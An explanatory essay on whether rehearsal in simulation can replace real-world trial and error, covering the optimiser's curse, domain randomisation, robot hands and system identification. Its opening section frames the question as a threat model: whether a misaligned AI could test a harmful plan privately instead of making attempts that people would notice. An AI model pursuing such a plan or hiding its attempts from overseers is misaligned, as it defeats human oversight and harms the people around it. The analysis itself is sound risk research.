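# Whether rehearsal in simulation can replace real-world trial and error in AI planning

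## What rehearsing a plan in simulation means, and what is in dispute

Rehearsing a plan in simulation means trying it out in a model of the situation before acting. The model may be software, a full-size replica, a tabletop exercise or an AI system's own predictions. Trial and error means acting in the real situation and learning from the result. Most planners do some of both. How far rehearsal can replace trial and error has become a point of dispute about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people around it. If such a system pursues a harmful plan but lacks some of the knowledge it needs, it may have to learn through attempts that other people can see, or it may be able to test the plan privately in a model until the plan works.

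Those who expect visible attempts draw a hopeful conclusion, and their argument has three premises:

1. The plan depends on facts that the AI does not have.
2. The AI can get those facts only by acting in the world.
3. People would notice the actions and understand what they were seeing.

If all three hold, an early attempt fails where people can see it, and they can respond before a better attempt follows. *Contra EY*, an essay from 2022, relies on the claim that new technology requires a long period of real-world trial and error. *The bullseye framework* describes failed attempts as warning shots.

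The possibility of rehearsal challenges the premise that an AI can get the facts it needs only by acting. A critic can accept that the AI is ignorant and that people are watchful, but argue that the AI could get the missing facts from a simulation. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* takes roughly this position, denying that trial and error is necessary in a domain whose structure is already known. Even a partly successful objection would weaken the argument. If rehearsal cut the real attempts from hundreds to two or three, or left only small measurements that would seem unremarkable, the AI would still have to act in the world, but people would have much less to notice.

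### The basic terms

A golfer thinking through a hole before playing it illustrates nearly all the terms used here. The state is where the ball lies, plus anything else that affects the next shot. An action is a choice of club and swing. A simulator is any system that takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state. The golfer's imagination is a simulator because it predicts where the ball will end up after a given swing, and the golfer learned to make these predictions from past shots. The counterpart in AI is a world model, a simulator that an AI has learned from data and can use to predict the results of its own actions.

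A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation, such as "from deep rough, play back to the fairway". Textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) write *s* for the state, *a* for the action and π for the policy. A rollout is a sequence of predicted steps in which each prediction is the starting point for the next, so an early mistake can carry through everything after it. The golfer performs a rollout by imagining the tee shot, then a second shot from where the imagined ball landed, and so on to the green. The horizon is the number of strokes the golfer looks ahead. Model error is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what happens, here the distance between the imagined landing spot and the real one.

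Imagining more outcomes does not reveal errors in the model used to imagine them. In *Learning through Simulation*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo consider a golfer who tends to predict that balls will land farther to the left than they really do. An imagined swing shows only where the golfer's current model predicts the ball will go, so a hundred more imagined swings would repeat the same bias. A hundred real swings would not expose the bias either, unless the golfer compared where the balls landed with where they were predicted to land.

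### Wrong settings and structural error

Finding an error in a simulator does not repair it. Sometimes the repair only requires correcting the value of a quantity the simulator already includes. A golfer who thinks the greens are slower than they are, for example, can correct that estimate with a few practice putts.

Structural error comes from something the simulator leaves out, and changing the simulator's settings cannot repair it. For example, a golfer's mental model might not include wind. If the wind blows steadily from the right all morning, the golfer can learn to aim a little right, and the model may then look accurate because it matches every result. When the wind reverses in the afternoon, that correction makes the miss worse. No single aim would have worked all day. The golfer can fix the model by adding wind as another setting to measure, but only after realising that wind matters.

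Such omissions are routine in engineering. In *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, Liu and David (2026) list object friction, air resistance, changes in light, noise and sensor delays among the seemingly minor factors that simulators often ignore. More data alone does not fix the problem. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) point out that a model stays biased even with an infinitely large, high-quality dataset if its form cannot match the process that generated the data.

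### What a rehearsal can teach

People use rehearsal to work out the consequences of what they already know, to compare candidate plans, and to learn new facts about the world. The first use is the least controversial. Suppose two glasses of equal height, one wide and one thin, are filled to the same level and tipped at the same rate. When asked which spills first, people often answer wrongly. If they close their eyes, hold out their hands and imagine tipping the glasses, they often correctly answer that the wide one does. They receive no new information, but the simulation lets them use knowledge they already had and could not consult without it.

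The philosopher Claus Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, treats all computer simulations as arguments. A run derives a conclusion from prior knowledge, and the conclusion is justified only if the premises are true and support it. On this view, simulation is valuable when a system is too complicated for people to work out where their premises lead. But it is hard to see how a simulation could establish a fact that the premises did not already contain.

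Learning new facts is therefore the disputed use. The philosopher Wendy Parker accepts that a simulation model provides no information beyond what is implicit in its assumptions, but she denies that this prevents its users from learning anything new. In *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* (2020), she gives the example of a man who knows his height (1.8 metres), his weight (75.5 kilograms) and how to compute a body mass index. He gains no new knowledge when he learns that his index is about 23.3, because what he knew already entailed it. Jane, by contrast, looks up a forecast from a simulation system she knows to be reliable and reads that tomorrow will be about 22 °C. She learns something new about the world, because nothing she already knew entailed the forecast. This is possible because other people measured the recent weather and entered the data into the system. Parker calls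 such a simulation result higher-order evidence, or evidence that other evidence exists.

The premise that an AI can get facts only by acting is too strong, because a simulator built on other people's measurements could give it facts that it never acted to obtain. But no simulator, however long it runs, can supply a fact that nobody has measured and that doesn't follow from existing measurements. The disagreement is therefore about whether the fact a particular plan depends on already follows from the records. That question has no general answer, so it has to be examined case by case.

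Simulation can extract more from the same data than one might expect. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe a method named Hallucinated Replay, in which an AI corrects its model from states that it wrongly predicted as well as from states that it observed. Trained on the same data, it does well in some cases where comparable methods struggle, particularly when the model's structure needs correcting and not just its parameters. However, the AI still corrects its imagined states against real observations.

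The other complication is that planners tend to want simulation where they can check it least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) reports the philosopher Eric Winsberg's point that scientists usually simulate phenomena for which data are sparse and experiments may be out of reach, so they cannot fully confirm the results by comparing them with observations. The same seems true of a secret plan that no one has tried before.

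### The optimiser's curse

Rehearsal can mislead a planner even when it is used only to rank plans, in a simulator with random errors that favour no plan over another. The plan with the highest score is probably good, but the simulator probably also overrates it, because overrating a plan raises its chance of coming first.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and the errors in their estimated values follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a planner who takes that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The average disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the best option then has the highest estimate more often. It is 0.54 when the gap between them is 1,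 and 0.07 when the gap is 3. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse". The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of an error in its simulation.

A planner with a fast simulator will compare far more than three plans. Suppose it compares 1,000, with true values drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, so that the average plan is worth 0. The simulator scores each plan at its true value plus an error, also independent and standard normal. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6.

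True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is true value and half is error. The winning plan's true value is about 2.3, whereas a perfect simulator would have found a plan worth about 3.2. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for the overstatement when the simulator has no overall bias, (1 − *h*²)σκ. Here *h*² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between plans, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are plans. In this example, the overstatement is 0.5 × 1.41 × 3.24, or about 2.3.

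Changing the size of the errors, with everything else the same, shows how little a high score means by itself:

| Standard deviation of simulator error | Average score of the winning plan | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect simulator) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 0.8 |

The less accurate the simulator, the better its top-scoring plan looks. A planner who knows how large the errors are can correct for this by shrinking the scores, which in the main example means halving them. This corrects the estimate of how well the plan will do, but it doesn't change which plan is chosen, because halving every score leaves their order the same. To know how large the errors are, the planner must also have compared some predictions with reality.

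These numbers give some support to both sides of the dispute. If a plan works only when its true value exceeds 3, a plan picked at random works about one time in 740. The plan that scores highest in the noisy simulator works about one time in six, and with a perfect simulator the figure would be about three in four. But the noisy simulator's top plan almost always scores above 3, so a planner that trusted that score would go ahead and fail about five times in six.

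The same bias arises with a single plan if the planner acts only on a favourable result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* analyses a mildly harmful change whose measurement error has a standard deviation equal to the harm. The error averages zero over all tests, but about 1.5 times the harm over the tests that the change passes.

All this assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so very large ones are rare. More search then always helps, and considering a million candidates instead of a thousand would raise the winner's true value from 2.3 to about 3.4. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the choice of the best-scoring candidate when true values lie within fixed limits. The winner keeps improving as candidates are added if errors follow a bell curve, but not if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones turn up fairly often. The winner's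 true value then eventually falls back to that of an average candidate, because extreme scores by then reflect little besides extreme errors. Even bell-curve errors can leave the planner worse off than choosing at random if they are largest for the worst candidates.

When Gui and colleagues examined real sets of answers from language models, scored by other models trained to predict quality, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. Structural error still seems a natural source of them. A golf simulator without trees will be about right for most shots but badly wrong for a shot through the woods, and a search for the shortest route to the green will find that shot. This is model exploitation, in which an optimiser finds plans that score well only because the simulator is wrong about them.

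A model can pass the usual checks and still have this weakness. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the problem of assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, and arranged the data so that no assignment policy could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses a predictive model to estimate how each person would have fared in other cities, still reported gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22–75%. Neither accurate predictions on fresh data from the same source nor the use of separate data to choose and evaluate the policy prevented the error. A model's bias can be small across the placements officials made but large across those an optimiser selects.

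The method that Bastani and colleagues regard as the gold standard uses no predicted outcomes. It takes records of people who were placed at random and counts only those who were sent where the new policy would have sent them. After seeing the criticism, one of the teams behind the published refugee studies produced estimates that did not depend on a predictive model, and these did establish a gain.

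## Robots trained in simulators whose settings are varied at random

Robotics researchers often guard against model exploitation with domain randomisation, which means training a policy in many versions of a simulator, each wrong in a different way. Before every practice run, a program picks settings such as friction and mass at random from chosen ranges, so a trick that depends on one wrong value of friction stops working when the value changes. Researchers hope that a policy that works in all the versions will also work in reality.

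### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI tested the method on a hard task using the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robot hand with five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to turn a block on the hand's palm to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. A run ended early if the hand dropped the block or spent 80 seconds on one turn. They trained the policy entirely in simulation because this kind of learning needs millions of samples, and a real hand is slow and breaks.

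The simulator was a rough copy of the real hand. It applied force directly at the joints, whereas tendons pull the real fingers, and it treated the fingers and the block as rigid. The team calibrated it against the real hand, then varied masses from 0.5 to 1.5 times their starting values, friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times, and the joints' resistance to movement from 0.3 to 3 times. The team also added crude imitations of things the simulator left out, including delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes on the block.

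In simulation the policy managed a median of 50 turns in a row. On the real hand the median was 13, and the ten runs ranged from 1 to 50. Policies trained with parts of the method missing did much worse on the real hand:

| Training | Median turns in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 13 |
| Full randomisation, but a policy without memory | 3 to 3.5 |
| Physical settings held fixed | 2 |
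| No imitations of missing effects | 2 |
| No randomisation at all | 0 |

Leaving out the imitations hurt performance as much as fixing the physical settings. This suggests that structural error mattered about as much as wrong values, though ten runs per policy is thin evidence. Some structural error also remained, as the block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand lacked. When the team tried a sphere, the hand never managed more than a few turns, perhaps because nobody had varied the settings that govern rolling. The screw holes were visible beforehand, but it is harder to predict that such details will matter.

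A year later Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, moved on to a much harder object. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to make the hand turn them. The team built a simulated cube from 26 pieces but made only a rudimentary attempt to match how a real one behaves. They relied instead on automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

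1. Start with a single value for each setting, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. Pick one setting, fix it at one end of its current range, and draw all the others at random.
3. Run the policy there repeatedly and average its results.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end of the range outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.
5. Repeat throughout training.

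By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is about 9.8), and the cube's mass ranged from 36 to 158 grams. Training took several months and gave the policy roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

On the real hand, the best policy completed an easier scramble needing 15 face turns in 60% of runs (six of ten) and a harder one needing 26 in 20% (two of ten). These runs used a special cube with sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the success rates fell to 20% and 0%. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges for the simulator's settings failed at both scrambles every time.

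The team also returned to the block task, and the results show how poorly simulated scores can rank policies. One policy, trained with hand-chosen ranges, averaged 42.5 turns in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. Another, trained for the same time with automatic ranges, averaged 40.5 and 13.3. Anyone choosing between them by simulated score would have picked the worse one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), recommends checking for this problem by calculating the correlation between simulated and real scores, where 1 is perfect. For the seven policies that Akkaya and colleagues tested on the block, the correlation works out to about 0.69.

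Rehearsal in simulation can also become outdated. The 2018 policy originally averaged 18.8 turns on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again, presumably because they had since modified the hand and its surroundings.

The robot hand only partly supports the view that rehearsal can replace trial and error, because the policy had no real-world practice but its designers had plenty. For the 2018 result, they spent months adjusting the randomisation ranges, trying a policy on the robot and adjusting the ranges again. Automatic randomisation removed much of that work, but the team still ran identical commands on the real and simulated hands, saw that the finger joints bent differently, and added a missing tendon to the model.

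### The best average over many simulators

Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the best average result over the possible settings. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) states this as an optimisation, which in slightly simplified notation is

π* = arg max over π of E[ *J*(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from *p*.

Here ξ is one complete choice of settings, *p* is the distribution from which the program draws it, and *J*(π, ξ) is the average total reward that policy π earns under those settings. E stands for the average over all the draws, and "arg max" for the policy that makes this average highest. The formula has no term for performance in the real world, so the method works only if a policy that does well on average across the draws also does well under the real settings.

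The choice of range therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a robot waiter carrying a full tray must pick a single speed. It spills if it goes faster than a limit that depends on the floor. Its reward equals its speed in metres per second, or zero if it spills. The real limit is 1.0 metres per second, but the designers do not know this, so in training they draw the limit uniformly at random from a range.

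| Range of limits in training | Speed with the best average | Reward in training | Reward on the real floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A narrow range that excludes the real values makes the policy brittle, though in this example it gives the best training score. A wide range makes the policy cautious and increases the amount of training it needs. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about 3 years of simulated experience to teach block turning without randomisation and about 100 years with it. Designers can use recordings from the real robot to decide where to put the range, an approach that *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses formally.

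The waiter can avoid most of the delay caused by caution if it can change speed on the way. It could set off at 0.7, watch how the liquid moves, and speed up once it has worked out how fast it can safely go on that floor. It needs memory to do this, because a single glance at the tray does not show how the liquid responded to the last few steps. OpenAI's policies had this kind of memory because they used a neural network that carries information from one moment to the next.

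There is good evidence that the policies used their memory to work out which settings they were in. One policy was never given the size of the block it was handling, but after five seconds in simulation, the contents of its memory were enough to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. In 10,000 simulated runs with the Rubik's Cube, Akkaya and colleagues found that the policy took about 1.6 seconds longer on its first flip of the cube than on later flips, which settled at about 4 seconds. When they erased its memory partway through, the policy slowed down again and then recovered.

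So the policy was still learning by trial and error within the run. Its first moves with a real cube served partly as probes, small actions that reveal something useful. Rehearsal had taught the policy to learn the facts about that cube in seconds, though it had not supplied those facts. This learning carried some risk, since the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a run.

### When the method must work

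In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, a policy trained this way does well in reality without any real-world practice. They consider a set of *M* simulators, one of which matches reality exactly. The policy trains on all of them without any sign of which one matches. Its shortfall is how much less reward it earns in reality, over a run of *H* steps, than the best possible policy would.

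If any two of the simulators respond noticeably differently to at least one action, the shortfall grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of *H*, so the policy loses almost nothing per step in a long run. If some of the simulators are hard to tell apart, the shortfall grows roughly as √*H* at most. In a run 100 times longer, the policy then loses about ten times as much in total, but only a tenth as much per step. Being able to identify the real setting is helpful but not essential, because two nearly indistinguishable simulators respond to a plan in nearly the same way, and confusing them adds little to the shortfall.

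The proof starts with a strategy that tries informative actions, rules out the simulators that do not fit the results, and then follows the best plan for those that remain. Suppose this strategy falls short by at most *C* in each of the *M* simulators, so its total shortfall is at most *M* × *C*. The policy with the best average across the simulators must have a total at least as low. Since no shortfall can be negative, that policy's shortfall in any single simulator, including the one that matches the real world, is also at most *M* × *C*.

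Friction and mass vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible simulators and *M* has no finite value. The limit on the shortfall then depends on the share of random draws that land close to reality, and halving that share roughly doubles the limit. Doubling the range of each of ten independent settings cuts the share by a factor of about 1,000. The actual shortfall can be smaller than the limit, and OpenAI's robot hand did better as its ranges grew, perhaps because the narrower ranges did not include the real-world values.

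Two assumptions limit how far the theorems apply to plans in general. The set of simulators must include one that matches reality, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average, so that no mistake is permanent. Without the second assumption, Chen and colleagues show, the shortfall can grow in proportion to *H*, the worst possible rate. A hand that drops its cube and cannot pick it up violates this assumption, as would a plan that allows only one attempt.

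Structural error in a simulator can keep the randomised set from containing reality. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a simulator's physical settings is equivalent to adding extra torque, or turning force, at the robot's joints. Randomisation covers reality only if one of those settings produces the same extra torque as the difference between the simulator and the real robot. Many simulators have no setting that could reproduce the uneven pull of a real motor, and some do not let designers vary the softness of a contact during training.

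One method randomises the form of the simulator's error as well as its size. At the start of each run, a small neural network is given random weights, and its output adds extra torques at the joints based on the robot's current state. A humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall and weighing 100 kilograms trained this way walked with no real training data, and the method beat ordinary randomisation both in simulation and on the robot. The designers had to guess how large an effect the simulator's errors might have at the joints, but they did not need to know what caused them.

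### Where robot simulators go wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues separate the error in a simulator from the loss of performance it causes, here called the sim-to-real gap. A simulator can be wrong in many ways that make no difference to a particular policy. They trace the errors that do matter to several physical sources:

- **Contact and friction.** Real surfaces deform, and they alternate between sticking, slipping and separating. Simulators usually reduce contact to a few points and use a simplified rule for friction.
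- **Actuators.** A simulated motor typically delivers the requested force at once. Real motors lag and have slack and dead zones, and the maker's own control software may alter commands in ways that users cannot inspect.
- **Delay.** Messages between a robot's parts arrive late or get lost, and the electronics that drive the motors add further delay.
- **Sensing.** The noise in a real camera or depth sensor depends on light, surfaces and movement, whereas many simulators add the same simple noise everywhere.
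- **Power and wear.** A battery's voltage drops under load, and heat and use change the robot over time.

Engineers can measure a delay once and enter it in the simulator, but wear is harder to account for because the robot keeps changing after the measurement.

Sensing gives the clearest example of a large error that a simple check would expose. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to judge the cube's orientation from camera images. When trained without randomised images, the network had an average error of about 4° in simulation and 129° on real photographs, so it was useless outside the simulator. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°. Testing the network on real photographs with known orientations was enough to reveal the problem, without the hand attempting anything.

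### Walking and handling objects in 2025 and 2026

Simulation has helped most with robots whose main task is to move themselves. Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that have beaten human champions at racing. They also say that measurements of the real machines helped make such results possible, so not all of these results came from simulation alone.

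Results are more uneven once a robot has to handle things. The humanoid in *SUGAR* (2026) was trained in simulation with guidance from videos of people. In real tests, with motion-capture cameras tracking it, it sat on a chair in nine out of ten attempts, carried a box in seven and pushed a box in six. Grasping can work well. *DexGrasp-Zero* (2026) reports success rates of 88%, 86% and 72% for one policy on three robot hands, each tried on ten objects in five positions. The surgical robot in *SimRetract* (2026) learned only from simulated demonstrations how to take over from a surgeon's hand a retractor, which is a tool that holds a wound open. It grasped the retractor in 90% of 50 real trials and completed the handover without the retractor losing its hold in 78%.

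Success rates are still low when robot arms attempt more varied tasks. The best of five models in *AffordSim* (2026) had an average success rate of 25%, with 40% on its best placing task and 10% on hanging a mug on a rack. A policy in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) averaged 35%. Most of these figures come from ten attempts per task, and the tasks differ, so they give only a rough idea of how much success rates vary.

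Even a low success rate after simulated training can beat the result of real-world training when real examples are scarce. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an existing robot model on tasks that combine walking with handling objects. With 100 examples per task, simulated and real data worked about equally well, with success rates of 43.3% and 46.7% respectively. With 800 simulated examples, the rate rose to 66.7%. When the researchers changed the starting positions, tables and objects, a policy with broad simulated training succeeded 69% of the time, against 23% for one trained on 100 real examples. Simulation's advantage here was that it could supply more examples, and more varied ones, with little effort. Mixing simulated and real data may work better still. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026)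 found that training on 45,225 simulated images plus 4,556 real ones beat training on either kind alone.

Simulated scores still do not reliably predict which version of a policy will work on a real robot. Across eight versions of the system in *SimRetract*, grasping success ranged from 80% to 96% in simulation and from 22% to 90% in reality. Removing an outline that marked the instrument in the camera image lowered success by six percentage points in simulation and by 68 on the real robot. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares plain and automatic randomisation on a stacking task. Plain randomisation scored higher in simulation (88.5% against 85.3%) but lower in reality (58.3% against 65.1%).

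Contact probably explains much of the difference between walking and handling objects. A walking robot's contact is mostly between the same feet and the ground, while a robot hand has to grip objects that differ in shape, weight and surface. *SimToolReal* (2026) tested a single policy in 120 real runs on tools not used in training. The policy did better with a 36-gram hammer than with a 331-gram mallet, and better with a thick spatula than with a thin one. In *HuGo* (2026), a humanoid's best policies succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one task and 66.7% on another that involved lifting a box, which slipped from the robot's grip more often than in simulation.

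Mistakes may also be easier to correct in walking than in handling objects. A robot that places one foot badly can often recover with its next step, but one that drops a box has to pick it up off the floor.

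## Correcting a simulator with a few real measurements

A designer who does not know how slippery a floor is can train a robot for every plausible floor, as in domain randomisation, or can go and measure the floor. System identification takes the measuring approach. It means estimating a simulator's settings from measurements of the real system, and it usually goes like this:

1. Choose some probes whose results depend on the unknown settings.
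2. Carry them out on the real system, and record both the actions and the response.
3. Replay the same actions in the simulator under many different settings, and keep the settings that come closest to reproducing the response.
4. Use those settings to predict a recording that played no part in the fit.
5. If the predictions are poor, use the improved simulator to choose better probes, and repeat.

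Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, write the fitting step as

θ̂ = arg min over θ of Σ ‖ *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ) − *s*ₜ₊₁ ‖².

Here θ is the list of settings, *f* is the simulator's prediction of the next state, and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state the real system reached. The sum is the total squared error over the whole recording, and θ̂ is the list of settings with the smallest total.

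### A block on a table

Suppose a robot has to push a block along a table so that the block stops at a chosen point. A block that starts at speed *v* slides a distance *d* = *v*²/(2μ*g*), where μ is the coefficient of friction between block and table and *g* is gravitational acceleration, about 9.81 metres per second squared. If the robot knows only that μ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, a block that starts at 2 metres per second could slide anywhere from 0.34 to 1.02 metres.

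One real push removes most of this uncertainty. If the block slides 0.50 metres, give or take 2 centimetres, μ must lie between about 0.39 and 0.42, a range roughly twelve times narrower than before. The simulator can now predict the results of pushes the robot has never tried. A push at 3 metres per second should send the block about 1.13 metres, give or take 5 centimetres, whereas the earlier prediction ranged from 0.76 to 2.29 metres. As a check, the robot tries a push at 1.5 metres per second, and the block slides 0.28 metres, as the simulator predicted.

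Now suppose the table ends 1.4 metres from the start, and oil spilled between 0.8 and 1.3 metres lowers the friction there to 0.05. Neither of the short slides reaches the oil, so the fit is excellent and the simulator passes its check. But the block pushed at 3 metres per second crosses the oil and goes over the edge at about 1.1 metres per second.

This is a structural error, because the simulator assumes the same friction everywhere and no single value of μ fits both the short slides and the long one. Repeating the first push a hundred times would only give a more precise value for the clean part of the table. A gentle push at 1 metre per second, starting 0.7 metres along, would have exposed the problem, since the block would have slid about 30 centimetres instead of the predicted 12.5. The robot could choose this push without knowing about the oil, by following the rule that probes should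 cover the conditions expected during the plan, which here means every stretch of table the block will cross.

### Minutes of data from a walking robot, seconds from a drone

This rule mattered for ANYmal, the four-legged robot in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee et al., 2019). The researchers had good equations for the robot's rigid parts but not for its actuators, where motors, springs, delays and control software all affect how a command becomes torque. They replaced this part of the simulator with a small neural network that learned to predict the torque from the joint's recent movement.

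To collect the data, the team made the robot's feet trace waves 5 to 10 centimetres high, at 1 to 25 cycles per second, while people disturbed the robot by hand. The feet repeatedly touched and left the ground, as they would in walking. When the recordings covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally during training. The team could record all 12 identical actuators at once, so they collected over a million samples in less than four minutes. They used about 90% of the samples for the fit and the rest for checking it.

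The network's average error on the held-out samples was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumed a perfect, instant response. The errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74 on later recordings of the robot walking under its trained policies. The robot fell before completing a step when it used a policy trained with the perfect-response model, and also when it used one trained with hand-built equations that the team had tuned for more than a week. With a policy trained using the network, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. It also learned to get up after a fall, and this worked on the real robot at the first attempt.

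Swift, a racing drone, needed even less data for its final corrections. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) first trained it on 100 million simulated steps, equivalent to more than 60,000 full-length practice flights. The policy then flew the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while a motion-capture system tracked the drone's exact position. The team compared these flights with the simulator and fitted one correction for unexplained accelerations and another for errors in the drone's own estimate of its position and motion. After more training in the corrected simulator, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and recorded the fastest time by half a second.

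The system used more real data than the 50 seconds, because the simulator's model of aerodynamic forces also came from flights on that track. Still, more flights of the same kind would probably have added little, since a second round of flying and fitting changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds. The corrections were specific to the conditions in which the team had measured them, and a change in lighting could make the system fail. Swift also took no account of its opponents, which extra solo flights would not have corrected, and collisions with the other drone caused four of its ten losses.

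### Settings that a recording cannot tell apart

A recording may also not be enough to determine a setting that the simulator does include. Engineers can't calculate the sliding block's mass from a recording of its slide, because mass cancels out of the formula. If the robot's next task is to lift the block, even a perfect measurement of the slide won't provide the mass it needs. Engineers call a setting identifiable if different values of it would produce noticeably different recordings.

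Often two settings partly mimic each other. Shin and colleagues give the example of a mass that moves against damping, a resistance that grows with speed. Under fast, abrupt pushing, a heavy mass with little damping moves in nearly the same way as a lighter mass with more. In a simplified version, θ is how strongly the object responds to a force *u*, φ is the damping, and *v* is the velocity. An error in one estimate then produces, on average, an error in the other:

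error in θ = error in φ × Σ*uv* / Σ*u*².

The fraction is large when force and velocity rise and fall together. Pushing twice as hard doubles both and leaves the fraction unchanged. It helps instead to alternate between moments when the object is accelerating but barely moving, so that mass dominates, and moments of steady speed, when damping dominates. Shin and colleagues built a method that searches for motions to separate dozens of settings in this way. In simulated tests, including two walking robots and a small drone, it reduced the error in the estimated settings by an average of 39.6% compared with the best earlier method.

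Fitted settings can improve a simulator's predictions even when the individual values are wrong. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) attached a 4.7-kilogram load to a real Unitree Go2 robot dog and fitted the simulator to its movements. The fit added only about 2.4 kilograms to the robot's simulated mass. It also raised the body's resistance to pitching and rolling by more than the load could explain, possibly because the recordings contained too little of either motion. The corrected simulator still predicted the robot's movements better than before, though it would probably be less reliable for movements unlike those in the recordings.

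The team first fitted the simulator's unknown settings to the robot's ordinary movements. It then searched in the simulator for a sequence of commands, about 40 seconds long, that would make the robot's motion as sensitive as possible to those settings, as measured by Fisher information. The search penalised commands that might make the robot fall. The real robot carried out the sequence, and the team fitted the settings again. On a separate 60-second recording, the error in predicted position was a third lower than with the original simulator.

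The chosen probes also improved performance on real tasks. Errors in the table are scaled so that a policy from the original simulator has an error of 100. That simulator already included the load at its nominal weight.

| Task on the real robot | Wide randomisation, no fit | First fit | Fit after chosen probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping forward | 175 | 60 | 48 |
| Jumping with a turn | 140 | 64 | 37 |
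| Following speed commands | 106 | 80 | 58 |
| Tilting the body on command | 85 | 96 | 73 |

Tilting gained almost nothing from the first fit, probably because ordinary movements had not tilted the body enough.

A robot can save further effort by measuring only what its task depends on. In *Poke and Strike* (2025), a robot exploring an object by touch is rewarded in training for finding the properties whose errors would most harm the task. It starts the task once its estimates are accurate enough that it will likely succeed. In *Wiggle and Go! System Identification for Zero-Shot Dynamic Rope Manipulation* (2026), a robot gives a rope one short wiggle and infers nine of its properties. It then strikes a target without a practice swing, with an error of 3.55 centimetres, about a quarter of the comparison method's.

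Both methods assume that a probe leaves the task largely unchanged. *Audit Before You Commit* (2026), which studies robots that probe and then get a single attempt, ensures this in its experiments by restoring the scene after every probe. Outside a laboratory, a probe may move the object or break it.

### When the simulator has the wrong form

Fitting a simulator's settings can make results worse if the simulator has the wrong form. The Go2's motors deliver less torque than commanded, and the shortfall grows near their limit. Sobanbabu and colleagues modeled this with a curve that levels off, fitted separately for each type of motor, and the error in the forward jump fell by 45%. Using a simple scaling factor instead raised the error to 30% above its level with no correction.

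Engineers who know what a simulator leaves out can sometimes add it. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, studied a robot leg that two motors drive through a linkage. Simulators often replace such a linkage with a chain of joints to simplify calculations, which omits some of the linkage's inertia and the load each motor's movement puts on the other. The team measured how the real leg responded to torques at different frequencies and added the missing terms. In single-leg tests, the error in joint position fell by 80.9%. When the whole robot walked in a circle, the gap between simulation and reality fell from 17.3% to 9.9%.

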